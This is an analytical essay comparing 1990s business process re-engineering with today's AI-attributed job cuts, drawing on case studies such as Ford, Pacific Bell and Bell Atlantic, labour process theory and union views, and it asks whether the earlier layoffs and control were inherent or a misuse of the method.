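# Does the history of business process re-engineering predict how AI job cuts will be contested and what safeguards they need?

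## What re-engineering was and what its critics charged

Business process re-engineering (BPR, or re-engineering) is the radical redesign of a company's work from start to finish around information technology. Consultants in the United States promoted it from 1990 on, and it held executives' attention for much of that decade. Critics charged that it dehumanised work, tightened managers' control and gave companies cover for mass layoffs. Employers who now cite artificial intelligence as the reason for cutting staff face much the same charges, and some writers treat the 1990s as a guide to what will happen next.

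Art Kleiner, in strategy+business' *Revisiting Reengineering*, traces the name "re-engineering" to 1987 and to Michael Hammer, a former computer science professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who was working with a small consulting firm, the Index Group. The firm had considered "transformation" but found it too soft. Hammer reached a wide audience with *Reengineering Work* (1990), published in the *Harvard Business Review*. *Reengineering Work* argued that companies had spent heavily on computers and gained little because they used them to speed up procedures that predated computers. Hammer wanted managers to abolish those procedures and design new ones around what a shared database made possible. His two main examples were a car maker and an insurer.

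### Ford and Mutual Benefit Life

In the early 1980s Ford employed more than 500 people in its North American accounts payable department, which pays suppliers. Management expected to cut that number by about 20% with new computer systems and tidier procedures. Then it found that Mazda did the same job with five people. Even after adjusting for Mazda's smaller size, Ford concluded that its department was five times as large as it should have been.

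The cause was how Ford checked its bills. The purchasing department sent accounts payable a copy of each order, the staff who received the goods sent a copy of the receiving document, and the supplier sent an invoice. Clerks had to match 14 items of data across these papers before Ford could pay, and they spent most of their time on cases where the papers disagreed. Ford solved this by eliminating the invoice. Under the new process, a buyer entered the order in a database. When the goods arrived, a clerk on the receiving dock looked for a matching order and either accepted the delivery or sent it back. The computer then compared three items (part number, unit of measure and supplier code) and prepared the cheque.

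Hammer reported that head count fell by 75% where Ford had installed this process. Later writers often convert the percentage into a number of people. Heaton's *The Reengineering Is Coming*, for example, gives a fall from 500 to 125. The arithmetic is right, but Hammer never gave the figure of 125, and he did not say whether Ford dismissed the clerks it no longer needed, moved them to other work or waited for them to retire.

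Mutual Benefit Life, then the eighteenth largest life insurer in the United States, is the closer precedent for today's AI deployments because its redesign relied on software that helped make decisions. Before the redesign, a policy application passed through as many as 30 steps, five departments and 19 people. It typically took 5 to 25 days, most of it spent waiting. (Hammer cited another insurer where an application spent 22 days in process and received 17 minutes of work.) The company's president demanded a 60% improvement in productivity, so his managers created the job of case manager. Each case manager handled an application from the day it arrived to the day the company issued the policy, using a workstation that ran an expert system, a program that applies specialists' knowledge to help less experienced people make sound decisions. Case managers could ask a senior underwriter or a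 physician for advice on difficult cases, but they kept control of the file.

One person replaced 19 on each application, but that does not mean the company dismissed 18 people for every case manager. Hammer reported that the company as a whole eliminated 100 field office positions, averaged a turnaround of two to five days, and could handle more than twice as many applications. The redesign also removed layers of supervisors, but it did not make the insurer financially secure. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Case Management and the Integration of Labor* calls the company "innovative (albeit financially troubled)".

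Both stories come from a consultant who chose them because they had worked. According to Pruijt (1998), in *Multiple personalities*, Ford had carried out its redesign as part of total quality management, a rival approach built on continuous improvement, and the promoters of re-engineering relabelled it afterwards. Pruijt therefore wanted researchers to separate projects that were called re-engineering from the start from those that were given the label later. This distinction matters for drawing lessons from the period, since the famous successes and the layoffs may come from different sets of projects.

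### Definition and spread

Hammer and the consultant James Champy supplied the standard definition in their 1993 bestseller, *Reengineering the Corporation*. *Business Process Reengineering* (Balachandran, 1999) quotes it as "the fundamental rethinking and radical redesign of business processes" to achieve "dramatic improvements" in areas such as cost, quality, service and speed. The important word is "radical", and Hammer had already ruled out small, cautious steps in 1990, when he called re-engineering "an all-or-nothing proposition with an uncertain result". The definition contains nothing about jobs, and a company could satisfy it without dismissing anyone.

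Davenport and Short (1990) proposed a similar approach, "business process redesign", in *The New Industrial Engineering*, which appeared in the same summer as Hammer's article and drew on research in nineteen companies. They defined a business process as "a set of logically-related tasks performed to achieve a defined business outcome", such as paying an insurance claim or developing a product. They presented their method as the successor to Taylorism, the engineer Frederick Taylor's system, in which managers and engineers designed each task and workers carried it out as instructed. Davenport and Short wanted to redesign everything between a customer's request and its fulfilment, rather than single tasks as Taylor had.

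Davenport and Short were more guarded than Hammer about the purpose of re-engineering. They wrote that cost reduction was a legitimate aim in combination with others but "insufficient in itself", and they listed the quality of working life among the objectives that companies often neglected. One of their successful cases was American Express, which built the knowledge of its best credit authorisers into an expert system. Davenport and Short measured the gains as a $7 million annual reduction in credit losses, a 25% reduction in the time each authorisation took and a 30% reduction in wrongful refusals of credit.

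The idea spread very quickly. Balachandran cites a 1994 CSC Index survey in which 69% of US companies had some re-engineering initiative in place. Some accounts, including Heaton's, wrongly give this as 69% of the Fortune 500, *Fortune* magazine's list of the largest American companies. Heaton cites Balachandran, who wrote "U.S. companies". Even the correct figure needs caution, because CSC Index, the former Index Group headed by Champy, sold re-engineering to clients. The survey covered about 600 companies in North America and Europe, judging from American Banker's *Bigger is better in reengineering, study finds*, which describes what seems to be the same study. The 69% presumably refers to the American companies in that sample, not to American business at large.

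A separate survey of Fortune 500 companies found a higher figure. In July 1994 a research firm telephoned 100 of them on behalf of Pitney Bowes Management Services, which sold outsourcing. *Reengineering increases productivity and empowers employees* (PM Network, 1995) reports that 83% of the companies had introduced re-engineering, as had 91% of those with more than 10,000 employees. All these numbers come from firms with a commercial interest in the trend, and they count any initiative, however modest, that a manager was willing to call re-engineering. The surveys show that the label was widespread by 1994, but not how many companies had redesigned anything as thoroughly as Ford.

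Estimates of the money involved are even rougher. Kleiner writes of a $50 billion consulting industry by 1994. In the Los Angeles Times' *American Executives Come to Grips With the Down Side of Downsizing* (1994), Peter Scott-Morgan of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little estimated that American companies were spending $7 billion to $10 billion a year on re-engineering. The two figures may not measure the same thing.

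### The three charges

Critics said that re-engineering dehumanised work. Willmott (1994), in *Business Process Re‐engineering and Human Resource Management*, objected to its "cursory treatment of the human dimension". Strassmann (1994), in *The Hocus-Pocus of Reengineering*, argued that mass dismissals left the remaining staff paralysed by fear.

Critics also said that re-engineering gave managers more control while promising workers more freedom. *Empowerment, change and information technology*, a 1996 review article, argues that re-engineering strengthened management's control by joining computer-driven change to talk of empowerment and teamwork. Pruijt calls this combination neo-Taylorism, meaning top-down streamlining that uses Taylorist solutions while claiming to enrich jobs.

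The public best remembered the charge that re-engineering served to justify downsizing, meaning large, deliberate cuts to a company's workforce. Pruijt records that in Britain the initials BPR came to stand for "bastards planning redundancies".

The evidence behind these charges was uneven. The academic critics based their charges about human cost and control largely on what the promoters had written, and much less on observation of re-engineered offices. On downsizing, the companies themselves gave testimony. In the Pitney Bowes survey, 68% of the companies that had re-engineered reported bad effects on their workforce, and 69% said that employees saw re-engineering as an excuse for downsizing (it is unclear from the write-up whether the 69% covers all the re-engineered companies or only those reporting bad effects). This is good evidence of what managers believed their staff thought, but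 not of whether the staff were right. The founders of the movement later apologised for having forgotten about people, though they continued to deny that layoffs had been the point.

### Three terms for AI job cuts

The argument about pretexts has returned with AI, and "downsizing" is too imprecise a term for it. An AI-attributed job cut is a staff reduction for which the employer gives AI as a reason, whether or not AI does the work or is the real cause of the cut.

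Suppose an insurer dismisses 200 claims clerks and names AI as the reason. If software already settles the claims, the explanation is at least plausible. If managers expect the software to settle them next year, this is an anticipatory layoff, a job cut made because the employer expects AI to do the work later. If the insurer has lost customers and would have dismissed the clerks anyway, it is AI washing, or presenting cuts made for other reasons as the result of AI. An outsider may be unable to tell these situations apart when the layoffs are announced. One round of layoffs can also involve all three, since managers may have several motives and may not be clear about them even to themselves.

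### What the record would have to predict

The history of re-engineering can predict something about AI job cuts only if it gives us reason to expect a particular outcome, and that outcome might not occur. Similarities between the two periods are not enough. Workers resent layoffs of every kind, and employers who cut staff have always preferred a reason that sounds like progress, so finding both again today would reveal little that is specific to re-engineering. Heaton forecasts that within two to four years a critical mass of organisations will admit that their AI investments have failed, and that consultants will return to sell them process redesign. This forecast can be tested, but it concerns returns on investment more than the dispute between employers and workers. Four other expectations bear directly on that dispute.

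Employers will cut jobs before they have finished redesigning the work. The clearest precedent is Pacific Bell, a telephone company that Thomas Davenport advised around 1994. It announced that re-engineering would eliminate 10,000 jobs, but Davenport told strategy+business that its process designs were nowhere near complete enough for anyone to have worked out how many people it would need. Hammer made a similar complaint to the Los Angeles Times, saying that many companies were getting rid of people without getting rid of the work. At Ford, one of his model cases, managers decided on many hundreds fewer clerks before they analysed the existing system, although the reduction itself accompanied the new process. The prediction can be tested for AI by comparing the date of a cut with the date on which a system took over the tasks, and by looking for backlogs or rehiring in between. It is wrong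 if most employers wait until the system has proved itself.

If the critics are right, control over the workers who remain will tighten. Among re-engineering's promoters, Hammer described case managers who worked autonomously, without a supervisor watching them, while Davenport and Short thought that information technology could lead to either empowerment or control. Kleiner's explanation of the method's appeal points towards control: chief executives no longer had to tell people what to do, because they could set up processes that in effect programmed the company. In an AI deployment, the signs of tighter control would be software that assigns, times or scores the remaining work, and fewer decisions that employees can take without approval. Wider discretion for those who stay would count against the critics.

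Responsibility for errors will become harder to place, though this is an inference from how re-engineered work was organised, with few documented disputes behind it. Part of the 1990s record points the other way. Hammer blamed the old chains of handoffs for blurring accountability, and his remedy was a case manager with total responsibility for an application. But he also gave that person an expert system and never discussed who should answer when its advice was wrong. Kleiner adds that the all-or-nothing approach left companies no time to fix faults in a new process, and put people at many sites under pressure to pretend that the faults did not exist. The practical test with AI is whether someone harmed by a mistake can find a named person who has both the duty and the power to correct it.

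One hypothesis to test is that opposition will succeed mainly where workers already hold enforceable rights, such as a union contract that restricts layoffs or a law that obliges the employer to consult staff before acting. Opposition succeeds if an employer withdraws or shrinks a cut, reinstates people, or accepts a binding limit on how it uses the system. Bad publicity alone does not count. The management literature of the time treated resistance as an obstacle to overcome and seldom recorded whether it achieved anything. Scott-Morgan said that when executives forced restructuring on people, resistance went "undercover, where it turns to sabotage and treachery", which suggests that workers had no better way to object. It would weaken the hypothesis if customers' complaints or public criticism regularly reversed AI job cuts at companies where workers had no such rights, or if workers with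 those rights fared no better than the rest.

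## The view that AI job cuts repeat re-engineering

Some scholars and trade unionists hold that the layoffs of the 1990s followed from re-engineering itself, however well or badly companies applied it. A redesign moved workers' knowledge into procedures and software. Employers then depended less on any particular worker, so they could more easily dismiss some and closely supervise the rest. Those who take this view expect AI to have the same effects, because it lets employers transfer workers' knowledge to software in many more kinds of work.

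### Pruijt's four identities

People who argued about re-engineering in the 1990s often meant different things by it. Pruijt sorted these meanings into four "identities": a management fad, a neo-Taylorist movement, a euphemism for downsizing, and a neutral label for any effort to reorganise a company around its processes.

The consulting and business-book trade made re-engineering a fad. It contained little theory, so readers could read their own concerns into it. It usually failed, even by the estimate of its promoters Hammer and Champy, who put the failure rate at 50% to 70%.

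The neo-Taylorist movement had more definite content, combining a promise of better jobs with Taylorist solutions. Hammer and Champy wrote that re-engineered companies wanted people who would make up their own rules. Yet their solutions included software that let generalists replace highly trained specialists, and central computer controls over decentralised organisations. Pruijt did not call this plain Taylorism, because re-engineering's ideas differed from Taylor's and it could occasionally lead to non-Taylorist results. Such results were by-products of Hammer and Champy's method, though, and a redesign could succeed without them.

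Pruijt cites a content analysis of 248 articles, which found that the principles of re-engineering were no different from Taylor's. Randle, Grey and Blair also denied, in *A Pernicious panacea*, that re-engineering was a break in management thinking. The content analysis covered what people wrote about re-engineering, which may differ from what happened in workplaces.

Some advocates were open about downsizing. Lyle Spencer promised in the subtitle of his 1995 book *Reengineering Human Resources* to reduce costs and head count by 50% to 90%. Hammer and Champy were more ambiguous. They said re-engineering was not downsizing, but that companies had to accept any downsizing that resulted.

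Pruijt then traced how the identities affected one another. Executives who disliked sharing control had a reason to switch to re-engineering from total quality management, which gave subordinates some control. Pruijt quoted Kleiner's remark that they could "program" the corporation "without ceding control". The neo-Taylorist content helped make the fad popular. It also made downsizing easier, and downsizing made workers afraid of anything called re-engineering. A redesign that gives workers more say needs their participation, which frightened workers were unlikely to offer. Consultants and researchers who might have pressed for such redesigns also avoided the label, so the movement had few people who could correct its bias.

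### Bell Atlantic and the exchangeable worker

The link between neo-Taylorism and downsizing matters most for AI. Pruijt wrote that "successfully applied Taylorism makes workers exchangeable." Once the work follows a standard procedure, one worker can replace another, and the employer risks little by letting someone go.

His example is Bell Atlantic, an American telephone company that Hammer and Champy presented as a model. It set out to redesign how it connected customers to their chosen long-distance carriers. The company planned to combine the steps into a single process run by case teams, then replace each team with one caseworker using new technology, and finally install technology that let customers do the work themselves. It expected its labour cost to fall by 93%.

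The 93% is a forecast from Hammer and Champy's book, and Pruijt does not report whether Bell Atlantic achieved it. The forecast is still good evidence of what the promoters considered a success.

The plan also suggests that a broader job does not protect the person who holds it. A lone caseworker handles more of the process than any member of the team did, which is the opposite of Taylor's narrow task. But if the technology supplies the expertise, the company can train a replacement quickly, and the caseworker has little bargaining power. Exchangeability explains less about the final stage, when customers serve themselves and the company no longer needs a caseworker.

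Hammer rejected the link between re-engineering and downsizing. In *Hammer-ing Home Reengineering*, a 1995 interview in The Christian Science Monitor, he said that downsizing eliminated people but left the work as it was, whereas re-engineering eliminated unnecessary work. A company might need fewer people after re-engineering, "but not necessarily". Bell Atlantic's plan counts as re-engineering by this definition, and it would have removed almost all the labour cost. Hammer's distinction is about how a company ought to arrive at a smaller staff, and it gives the staff no protection.

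### Empowerment by order

Hammer and Champy wanted Bell Atlantic's case teams to be motivated by commitment, even though later stages of the plan would eliminate those teams. *Re-engineering organizations* (Grey and Mitev, 1995) criticised re-engineering for contradictions in its use of commitment, empowerment and technology, and this looks like one of them. Managers who impose a redesign have already made the decision that most affects workers, which is whether their jobs should exist. They may let a caseworker approve an order alone, but that gives the caseworker no say in the decision.

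Strassmann wrote that re-engineering resembled a coup d'état more than a parliamentary democracy. Thommesen's *The Reengineering Revolution* (2000) reviewed a book of critical essays whose editors made a similar charge. They argued that re-engineering mystified "empowerment" while calling for highly authoritarian leadership, especially during the redesign.

Willmott complained in 1994 that re-engineering trivialised the dilemmas of redesigning people's work. A year later, in an article that Pruijt quotes, he asked, "Will the turkeys vote for Christmas?" The people who do a job know best how it works, including the exceptions and shortcuts that manuals leave out. If they expect a redesign to remove them, they have good reason to keep that knowledge to themselves. An employer who intends to cut staff therefore has to redesign the process from the top down, without their willing help. Workers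 who kept their jobs could also feel threatened. Pruijt quotes a middle manager at a pharmaceutical company who felt like a turkey that had survived Thanksgiving and could see Christmas coming.

The movement's language gave staff little reassurance. Hammer told *Computerworld* in 1994 that re-engineering was "basically taking an axe and a machine gun to your existing organization". Grint and Case (1998), in *The Violent Rhetoric of Re‐engineering*, explained this language historically by interpreting re-engineering as "inverse colonization", in which American managers absorbed Japanese ideas while revolting against Japan's growing influence. Grint, Case and Willcocks (1996) had earlier argued, in *Business process reengineering reappraised*, that re-engineering used technology to root out an organisation's past and required "collective forgetting". If so, experienced workers were a problem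 for re-engineering because they remembered how the organisation had worked before.

The rhetoric of re-engineering's advocates is weaker evidence than the jobs they design. Nettle (2004) compares the criticism of re-engineering to a trial in which the character of the accused sets the tone, and counts Hammer and Champy's violent language as part of that character. But a consultant who talks about machine guns can still improve the jobs at a client's firm. The language matters mainly because it could make staff less willing to help with a redesign.

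### Labour process theory and the unions on AI

Most scholars who now apply these ideas to AI work in labour process theory, the study of how employers control work and how workers respond. Harry Braverman founded it with *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). An employer who hires someone buys that person's capacity to work, and how much work results depends on who controls the job. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) summarises Braverman as arguing that managers gain control by separating conception (planning the work) from execution (carrying it out). Workers left with narrow steps need less training and cost less. They closely resemble Pruijt's exchangeable worker.

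In *Introduction*, which opens a journal issue on Braverman, Anderson, Ling and Brophy (2026) count AI automation among the techniques employers use to extract value from workers. They write as Marxists who want research to build working-class power, and acknowledge that other labour process scholars prefer a more neutral "normal science".

*Real Subsumption and AI* (Mikamoto, 2026), in the same issue, gives two examples from Japan. At Nichirei Foods, a frozen-food company, experts used to rely on experience to assign workers to production. An AI system now bases the assignments on past plans and decisions. Kirin, a brewer, interviewed skilled workers at each factory and built their know-how into a production-planning system. Training a professional brewer ordinarily takes ten years or more.

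Mikamoto thinks AI changes the struggle between managers and workers over what workers know. Taylor's managers had to extract that knowledge, and workers resisted. An AI system absorbs it as data while the operation runs, so workers have no obvious moment to refuse. If she is right, employers no longer need workers to cooperate in eliminating their own jobs, and AI deployment could be harder to resist than re-engineering was. Her cases only partly support this claim. Kirin had to ask its skilled workers what they knew, and they could have held something back. Both systems also predate today's generative AI, and she doesn't say how many jobs were lost at either company.

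Allan Kelly, a software practitioner, doubts that AI systems capture so much. In *Is AI repeating the historic mistakes of BPR?*, he recalls working on the reorganisation of British Railways and sees the same aggressive language, forced adoption and disregard for tacit knowledge (what people know but have never written down) in AI projects. He argues that a language model contains no information about how a particular company works unless somebody has written it down. That claim is too strong for systems that learn from operating records, as Nichirei's does. Kelly also expects AI adoption to become more moderate with time, as re-engineering did. He therefore differs from labour process scholars, who see the repetition as a strategy rather than a mistake.

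Other writers differ on how inevitable the outcome is. In *Le travail au temps de l'IA*, a review of the sociologist Juan Sebastián Carbonell's *Un taylorisme augmenté* ("An Augmented Taylorism"), Jarrige (2025) writes that AI splits work into still smaller tasks but that people can resist it. In *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, Liu draws on Marx and the economist David Ricardo to argue that displacement and insecure employment are "built into the internal logic" of the digital capitalist economy.

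The Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union that represents telephone and call-centre workers, makes the comparison from experience. In *CWA Is Leading a Worker-Centered Approach to AI and the Future*, its president, Claude Cummings Jr., says that earlier technologies sped up members' work and turned complex jobs into "deskilled box-checking". He calls the tactics of today's technology executives "nothing we haven't seen before". He adds that members often correct AI's errors while employers use AI to cut jobs, intensify surveillance and automate management.

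CWA's *The Union Difference in Telecom Builds on Past Fights Over Workplace Technology* presents the union's current campaign over AI at AT&T as a continuation of an 18-day strike more than 25 years ago at Bell Atlantic, the company in Pruijt's example. Members in that strike sought protection against the abuse of new technology. Britain's Trades Union Congress is more cautious. Cantwell-Corn's *Building a pro-worker AI innovation strategy* lists a loss of bargaining power among deskilled workers as one of several competing forecasts.

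### From Bell Atlantic to an AI deployment

If an insurer's executives choose an AI system for the claims department and set a savings target before the clerks have seen it, they are re-engineering as Pruijt described it. But many workers take up AI without any such plan. The recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) often decided for themselves which tasks to hand over to it.

The clerks' knowledge then moves into the system, and the insurer can hire people who know less. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) derives this step from a mathematical model in which a firm decides how much knowledge to require of its workers, who refer the problems they cannot solve to experts. In the model, adopting AI is worthwhile only if its quality exceeds a threshold, which is lower where AI saves more time. Above that threshold, every improvement in the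 AI lowers the amount of knowledge the firm should require.

The same model gives a reason to doubt that savings will arrive smoothly. When tasks take long enough, each expert can support fewer workers at first, because less knowledgeable workers refer more problems upwards. The number rises again only once the AI is good enough to outweigh those referrals. The insurer might therefore replace experienced clerks with cheaper ones and find itself short of senior staff. The model describes what is cheapest for a firm, and real employers may choose otherwise.

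Evidence from actual work is mixed on whether AI deskills workers. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that deskilling compounds for freelancers, because they learn mainly through paid jobs and AI changes the work that clients offer them. Among the recruiters in *Resume-ing Control*, some junior staff feared that they could no longer do parts of their job without AI, while others used it to learn new skills. One team ranked candidates inappropriately after using AI-written criteria that nobody had reviewed. Some of these recruiters seem to have lost skill through their own habit of delegating to AI, whereas the managers Braverman described deliberately took planning away from workers to make them interchangeable. The employer may end up with interchangeable workers in both cases.

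Next, the insurer uses this exchangeability to cut jobs. The mapping is weakest at this step. Exchangeable workers are cheap to replace, but an employer can respond by lowering wages, moving the work elsewhere or buying more of it instead of cutting jobs. Fortune (2026) quotes the view that AI has made the work of call centres in the Philippines cheaper and faster, and that companies are "buying more of it, not less". Exchangeability may also be unnecessary for job cuts. If an AI system can settle a claim from start to finish, the insurer can dismiss its most skilled clerk without first making that clerk's work routine. The deployment then goes straight to the last stage of Bell Atlantic's plan, and Pruijt's mechanism explains little of the cut.

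Another difficulty concerns which workers lose their jobs. Pasquinelli (2026), in *Vectors for Workers*, writes that employers have historically automated where labour was costly and resistance strong, though he allows for other factors. That would put unionised staff at greatest risk. Yet CWA says that AT&T employees without union representation were three times as likely to lose their jobs as those with it. The comparison comes from a union with an interest in the result, covers different occupations and does not isolate losses due to AI, but it gives little support to the idea that employers cut jobs where resistance was strong.

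AI also threatens managers, which seems at first to break the parallel with Taylorism. NABET-CWA's *CWA Local Vice President Gives Powerful Testimony in Congressional AI Hearing* reports an AT&T technician's testimony that call-centre tools automated scheduling, training and performance evaluation as well as frontline tasks. Mikamoto expects management to become largely obsolete, although she says a new kind may emerge to subordinate workers to AI. By contrast, Anderson and colleagues summarise Robert Ovetz's argument that learning-management software and generative AI have increased the number of managers in universities.

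Cutting middle managers would not reduce control from the top. Re-engineering also removed layers of supervisors, and Kleiner argued that by "programming" the corporation, executives could keep their power without the chain of command. Søren Gunge, in the book that Thommesen reviewed, argued that formal rules continue to structure work after a company has built them into software. AI job cuts therefore resemble re-engineering more than Taylor's factory, which needed many supervisors.

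Finally, the insurer announces the cuts and names AI as the reason. Jacobin's *The AI Gold Rush Is Cover for a Class War* (2025) argues that companies are using the AI boom to rewrite the social contract "under the guise of technological inevitability". Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*, reports a similar suspicion from Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm that doesn't share Jacobin's politics. This matches Pruijt's description of re-engineering as a euphemism, but it fits poorly with the rest of his account. If AI is only an excuse, nobody has redesigned the work, and no transfer of knowledge made the cuts possible.

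### Whether the outcome was a choice

Pruijt himself raises the main objection to the claim that cuts and control were built in to re-engineering. He knew of process redesigns that departed from Taylorism and had documented some in a 1997 book. Hammer and Champy's definition did not rule them out. Davenport fitted only part of Pruijt's description of neo-Taylorism. He designed from the top down, but he did not accept Taylorist solutions uncritically or assert that workers would get better jobs.

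United Parcel Service re-engineered its deliveries to make them faster and supervised drivers more closely. It reversed this approach after learning that customers cared less about the promised delivery time than about talking to the drivers, who were also its best advertisement. The company added drivers, gave them more time with customers and reduced supervision.

These cases show that process redesign need not deskill workers or eliminate their jobs. They are consistent with Pruijt's weaker claim that managers had alternatives but most of the pressure was against choosing them. Even Davenport gave concrete cases and measurements for the Taylorist options and left the others vague. The alternatives depended on workers' trust, which the layoffs had damaged. UPS changed course after it found a commercial reason to, but an insurer whose customers are content with automated claims handling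 may never find one.

Most of those who think AI job cuts repeat re-engineering accept that the outcome is still open. Cummings denies that AI's effects are "inevitable or predetermined" and wants the affected workers to guide its introduction. IPPR, a British think tank, thinks AI is likely to degrade or displace work unless there are guardrails that favour workers, but could complement human labour if employers consult and involve their staff. On this view, AI will bring deskilling and job cuts mainly where workers have no part in designing how it is used.

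Pruijt similarly predicted that projects called re-engineering would increasingly show a Taylorist bias. He noted that testing this would require careful observation of skill and control on the shop floor. For AI, the useful comparison is between deployments that workers helped design and those that executives imposed, in companies doing similar work. Consultation alone may not produce a fair test, because workers in the position of Willmott's turkeys have little reason to explain how they do their jobs until their employer promises not to cut those jobs.

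## The view that re-engineering was a sound method misused

The founders of re-engineering and some of its more sympathetic critics thought that companies had misapplied a good idea. They argued that redesigning a process could make it faster, cheaper and more accurate, but that it was slow and difficult work, and many executives simply cut staff and called that re-engineering. On this view, the layoffs of the 1990s show that managers were impatient, not that redesign was unsound. Several of them now think that companies are making the same mistake with AI.

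### Pacific Bell

The best-documented example is Pacific Bell, then California's dominant telephone company. In January 1994 it announced a restructuring that would cut 10,000 jobs over four years and save about $1 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *Pacific Bell Plans to Close Its 2 Divisions in Anaheim* (1994) reported that 3,000 of the jobs would go in the first year and that the company expected to have 41,000 employees at the end of 1997. Davenport thought the announcement premature because the company's process designs were far from complete.

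A case study of the company's first re-engineering project supports him. *The Reality of Business Reengineering* (Stoddard, Jarvenpaa and Littlejohn, 1996) describes how Pacific Bell redesigned its order process for Centrex, a telephone service for businesses. An order typically took 5 to 15 days and 8 to 10 people, and often involved 11 computer systems. In 1991 a team spent 60 days designing a replacement. One case manager, helped by an expert system, would fill 80% of orders alone, and a team of specialists would handle the rest. The designers aimed to cut internal costs by 75% to 80% and to eliminate errors.

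In a 60-day trial in early 1992, average service time fell from five days to 2.3. But the four employees who ran it were high-performing volunteers who handled only simple orders, and the company had no comparable record of earlier errors. The regional offices then found the design much harder to use. By the end of 1993, five of the seven regions had started pilots, and none had met the original goals. Two had kept the old job roles because changing them would have required difficult negotiations with the union, and programmers were still building much of the software. Managers had planned an 18-month roll-out, but 30 to 36 months proved more realistic.

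Centrex was only one process. During 1993 Pacific Bell listed 80 changes covering every major process in the company, and Stoddard and colleagues judged that most were at least as large as the Centrex project. When the company announced the 10,000 job cuts in January 1994, it had too few finished designs to have worked out that number from them.

The Centrex project cut costs per order by 36% to 50% in the regions that measured them, and customer satisfaction was 90% or higher. One regional manager attributed 80% of the productivity gain to seating the people who handled an order together, and the rest to new technology. Pacific Bell therefore had some reason to expect that it would eventually need fewer people, but it could not tell from savings on Centrex orders how many employees the whole company could do without.

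Pacific Bell also had an earlier reason to shrink, which was to prepare for competition. Its parent, Pacific Telesis, announced 11,000 job cuts over five years in January 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *PacTel Layoffs* (1990), and re-engineering did not begin until late that year. The Los Angeles Times' *Pacific Bell to Cut 600 Managers by End of Year* reported that by September 1992, 4,300 of the company's 18,000 managers had retired under a separate programme. When long-distance carriers entered its market for toll calls within California in January 1995, Pacific Bell cut its toll prices by an average of 40%.

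At the end of 1993, Pacific Bell set up a single reserve of about $1.1 billion to pay for both workforce cuts and the restructuring of its processes. Its *Form 10-Q* (1994), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, records that 1,800 employees left in the first three months of 1994. Its *Form 10-Q* (1995) states that the company was still refining its "reengineering and force reduction plans" in November 1995, nearly two years after announcing the target. By then it was spending the reserve mainly on re-engineering projects. Pacific Bell settled on the number of jobs first and continued the redesign afterwards, so it does not fit the simplest version of the misuse argument, in which companies skip redesign altogether.

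In January 1996 a group of former managers sued Pacific Bell, claiming that the company had told them it was eliminating their jobs but had created identical ones for contract staff without benefits. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-PacBell Managers File Suit* (1996) reports that the company considered the suit baseless. If the managers were right, Pacific Bell had got rid of people without getting rid of the work, which was what Hammer had complained of. Three months later, a little more than halfway through the four-year plan, Pacific Telesis agreed to a $16.7 billion takeover by the Texas company SBC (Los Angeles Times, *PacTel Acquired in $16-Billion Deal by Texas Baby Bell*).

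### The apologies

The founders of re-engineering began apologizing in 1995 for having forgotten about people. According to Kleiner, Hammer apologized in an interview with The Wall Street Journal, Champy in an article for the business magazine Across the Board, and Davenport in a cover story for the first issue of Fast Company. Heaton quotes Hammer saying he "wasn't smart enough" and had been "insufficiently appreciative of the human dimension".

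They apologised for an omission but did not renounce the method. When Kleiner told Hammer that re-engineering had been a great lost opportunity, Hammer replied, "It's not entirely lost yet." Champy defended it more directly some years later in *People and Process*, writing that he and Hammer had understood what "real" process change would do to people. He recalled an executive whose company did not know how to re-engineer, "so it just downsized" and expected the remaining staff to work out how to do the job.

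Champy names neither the executive nor the company, so the story illustrates the misuse view better than it supports it. His claim to have understood the effect on people is also hard to reconcile with having forgotten about them. He had been quite open about job losses in 1994, when Vansina and Taillieu's *Business process reengineering or socio-technical system design in new clothes?* quoted him as saying that re-engineering almost always led to "fewer but smarter people", with an average staff reduction of 20%. He was describing the results of the method he recommended rather than of its misuse.

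Davenport later said that he would never have imagined people losing their jobs because of his ideas. This is hard to accept in full, because he and his colleagues built their consulting practice partly on the story of Ford, where a redesign eliminated three-quarters of a department. He may have meant that he had not foreseen layoffs on the scale that followed, or layoffs without any redesign.

### Redesign with the staff taking part

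Two alternatives to re-engineering were available at its height. Strassmann called re-engineering "a great idea" but thought its promoters had repackaged old industrial engineering and added an enthusiasm for revolution. His alternative was "business-process improvement", in which the employees a change would affect chart how the work is done now, propose improvements, and estimate the savings and risks of each. Managers settle any remaining disagreements.

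Strassmann's example was a government agency that spent $10.05 to issue each pay cheque, while a commercial firm spent $1.67. Employees were helping to chart a cheque's route through the controller, the personnel department, a regional processing centre and the auditors. They could then ask, for example, whether the controller might approve cheques in advance instead of seeing each one. The agency was still drawing its charts when Strassmann wrote, so his example shows how the method works but not whether it succeeds. He also accepted that many existing jobs might disappear, and he thought re-engineering could be justified as a last resort when a company had no time left.

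Sociotechnical design gives employees a larger role, as they help design their jobs and the technology together. Enid Mumford, a British social scientist, developed a method of this kind for computer systems, in which future users set goals for their own job satisfaction alongside the technical goals. Vansina and Taillieu, who worked in the same tradition, found that re-engineering had borrowed much from it, including the practice of designing work from scratch. They approved of re-engineering's very ambitious targets, because modest ones encourage people to try harder instead of rethinking how they work. They objected mainly that re-engineers ignored the legitimate needs of employees, both those who stayed and those who left.

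Vansina and Taillieu had taken part in redesigning a General Motors paint shop in Antwerp. Study groups drafted proposals for parts of the operation, and a work group of about 30 people, including union representatives, combined them. The study groups had to consider how each change would affect people's pride and interest in their work, as well as output. A proposal could go to senior management only once the work group felt that its members could work together as the new design required. This gave the work group something close to a veto. Vansina and Taillieu give no figures for the effect on output or jobs.

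Employees may not want such a role. Vansina and Taillieu cite an estimate by the researcher Jean Neumann that two-thirds of a workforce typically decline to take part in organisational change when given the chance. Those who do take part may find themselves designing changes that eliminate their colleagues' jobs, which the Antwerp procedure did not forbid.

### The same lesson for AI

In *Why It's Hard to Redesign Work Processes with AI* (May 2026), Davenport wrote that several companies he knew in the 1990s had claimed to re-engineer "but were really just laying off people", and that he was not surprised to see companies doing this with AI. He argued that most companies lack a clear idea of what their processes are or who is responsible for them. Putting a major new process into practice can take many months and many millions of dollars, so it is much easier to "AI wash".

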